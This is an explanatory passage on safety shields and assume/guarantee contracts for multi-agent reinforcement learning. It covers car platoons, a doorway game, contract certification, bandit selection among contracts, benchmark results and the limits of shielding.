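The main example is a line of ten cars, nine of which have a controller. Each car must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. A car can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. The rear car has no car behind it, so it can guarantee, without relying on any other car, that it won't hit the one ahead. The next car's guarantee depends on that one, and so on up the line.

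Each shield needs only two speeds and one gap, so it is small. Computing one took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it. A central shield for only two controlled cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate one took 3 seconds.

The shielded cars, trained one after another, had a cost of 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best policy that MAPPO found without a shield. A lower cost means shorter gaps between cars, and the unshielded cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. In a chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents did better, with a cost of 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

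Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". A fixed order can also be too restrictive. For example, suppose two climbers on one rope move in turn, and each promises never to fall and to hold the rope while the other moves. The climber who comes first in the order can't rely on the other, so can never move. Different promises might avoid this problem, but someone would have to find them.

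### Contracts that rely on one another

Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on one another's promises in both directions. Their method has five steps:

1. **Divide the requirement.** Give each agent $i$ a safety formula $\varphi_i$, so that together the formulas imply the team requirement: $\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\Rightarrow\Phi$. This set of promises is a contract. At the doorway, the right robot can promise never to Go while the left one is also at the door. The left robot promises that they never crash, which it can do while Going only because the right robot yields.
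2. **Track every promise.** Turn each promise into a monitor, and combine all the monitors with the game.
3. **Certify the contract.** Start with the combined states in which nobody has broken a promise. Keep a state only if the agents have non-empty masks $M_1,\dots,M_n$ such that every combination of permitted actions leads to states that remain. Repeat until nothing changes. The contract passes if the starting state remains.
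4. **Hand out the masks.** Each agent gets its own $M_i$. If several sets of masks qualify, the program picks the one with the most actions in total. Each agent must be able to work out its mask from the contract and its own observations.
5. **Choose a contract.** Repeat steps 1 to 4 for many candidates, keep a library of those that pass, and learn which one gives the team the highest reward.

Step 5 uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records their average reward. Once it has tried every contract in the library, it picks the one with the highest score:

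$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the average reward under contract $C$, $N_C$ is the number of blocks run under it, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials. After every block, the algorithm multiplies all old counts by 0.95, because the agents keep improving and early results go out of date. A contract untried for 50 blocks keeps only 8% of its count, so the algorithm eventually returns to it unless $\beta$ is 0.

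Switching is safe because every contract in the library has passed certification and the agents switch only between episodes, but the agents must agree on which contract is active. If the left doorway robot follows "right yields" while the right robot follows "left yields", both may Go.

The bandit also doesn't determine which doorway robot should yield, since both contracts give the same total. Designers who want equal payoffs could use the shared coin to choose the contract before each run.

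### Why the circle is sound

Circular promises can easily lead to unsafe actions. Suppose each doorway robot has a proof that it can Go, assuming the other robot will yield. Each proof is valid if its assumption is true, but if both robots act on their proofs, they enter the doorway at once.

Certification prevents this by testing the masks together. If the contract requires the right robot to yield, masks that let both robots Go fail in step 3 because that joint action breaks the right robot's promise.

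The guarantee then follows by induction over time steps. At the start, no promise has been broken and the state is certified. If both conditions hold at one step, any combination of permitted actions leads to another certified state, so both also hold at the next step. Each agent relies on what the others have done so far and on the masks that restrict them now, never on a promise that has not yet been proved.

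### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six cooperative tasks, each with two or three learning agents. The table shows what must never happen in each task and whether ordinary separate shields exist for it. Such shields must enforce the requirement whatever the teammates do.

| Task | What must never happen | Do ordinary separate shields exist? | Contracts certified |
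|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | The runner loses its way back through a door | No | 1 of 2 |
| Warehouse (RWARE) | An empty robot blocks one carrying a requested shelf | No | 16 of 1,369 |
| Connector | An agent's reserved route gets blocked | No | 81 of 4,097 |
| Flatland | Trains get stuck facing each other | Yes | 337 of 4,097 |
| Level-Based Foraging | An attempt to load food fails | Yes | 390 of 4,097 |
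| Car Platoon | A gap becomes too small or too large | Yes | 22 of 12,001 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. A holder could step off at any time, so a runner that can't rely on the holders has to stay out of the doorways. In the certified contract, both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

The certified masks exclude violations by construction, so the main comparison is about reward. Where ordinary separate shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and came closer to the reward of a shielded central learner, which chooses all the agents' actions together.

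The most permissive safe masks don't always lead to the most reward. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, two agents may stand beside food that neither can load alone, and masks are safe if they rule out failed attempts to load. A mask that lets an agent choose between loading and another action isn't safe, because one agent might load while the other doesn't. The safe options are to forbid both agents from loading, which leaves each with five other actions, or to allow them only to load, which leaves each with one action but gets the team the food.

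The library for this task also contained safe contracts with low rewards, so Adalat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 to stop the bandit from returning to them. They have no proof that the bandit finds the best contract, and the agents cannot achieve the best safe behaviour if no contract in the library permits it.

The evidence on reward is limited because each setting had only three training runs. Choosing between contracts added no material training time, not counting the time needed to build the library. The experiments show that contracts improve on shields that assume nothing about teammates, but they don't compare contracts with the right-of-way algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, which can find coordinated masks without any promises.

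### What a shield can't cover

**The model has to be finite and correct.** Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. A model can still be coarse. Theirs recorded only the agents' relative positions, so one shield worked on four maps. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2023) also derives restrictions from a simplified model and adds a way to adapt them when the environment changes. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer and colleagues learn a shield without a model or a written requirement. Shields can then be used for more tasks, but the proof above needs a complete list of possible transitions, which data alone can't supply.

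Searching for contracts takes a lot of computation. Adalat and colleagues considered only short formulas and at most 12,001 candidates, and each check covers the whole team's states. With ten agents and a three-state monitor for each promise, the monitors alone could multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The ordered method scales better because each shield covers only what one agent observes.

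*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) generates contracts directly from a team task instead of searching for them. Each contract covers one subtask and sets a minimum probability of success. In three benchmarks with five training runs each, all final evaluations succeeded. The contracts concern task completion, which a shield doesn't ensure, so they don't replace masks that forbid unsafe actions.

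**Every agent has to obey its mask.** Suppose the left robot always Goes because a contract requires the right one to yield. If the right robot's mask fails and that robot also Goes, they crash as often as they would without any shield. When neither mask relies on the other robot, a single failure can't cause a crash, because the other robot is Waiting. Contracts therefore give up some protection against faults in return for better performance. If the right robot has a separate owner, it also has an incentive to bypass its mask, since it still gains by Going.

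An ordinary shield can't use a risk budget, because it blocks every action that has any chance of causing a violation. If every movement carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip, the shield blocks all movement, and if standing still is risky too, no shield exists.

Shields for a single agent can allow some risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the probability of safety above a chosen level throughout training, in a finite model with known safety dynamics. *ProSh* (2025) restricts the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, instead of removing actions. *RECREG* (2026) sets a risk budget for each step. If the budgets sum to at most $\epsilon$, and a backup policy meets the same limit from every starting state, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. A total budget of 5% could allow 2.5% at the first step, 1.25%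 at the second, and half the previous step's amount at each later step.

With several agents, safety again depends on how their actions combine. In the doorway game, a rule that each robot may Go with probability at most ½ keeps the crash probability within 5%, as long as the robots randomise independently. If both Go whenever the same coin lands heads, each still obeys its own limit, but they crash in about 13% of runs. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises to future work. Such promises would have to cover how the agents' random choices are related as well as how often each agent takes a risk.
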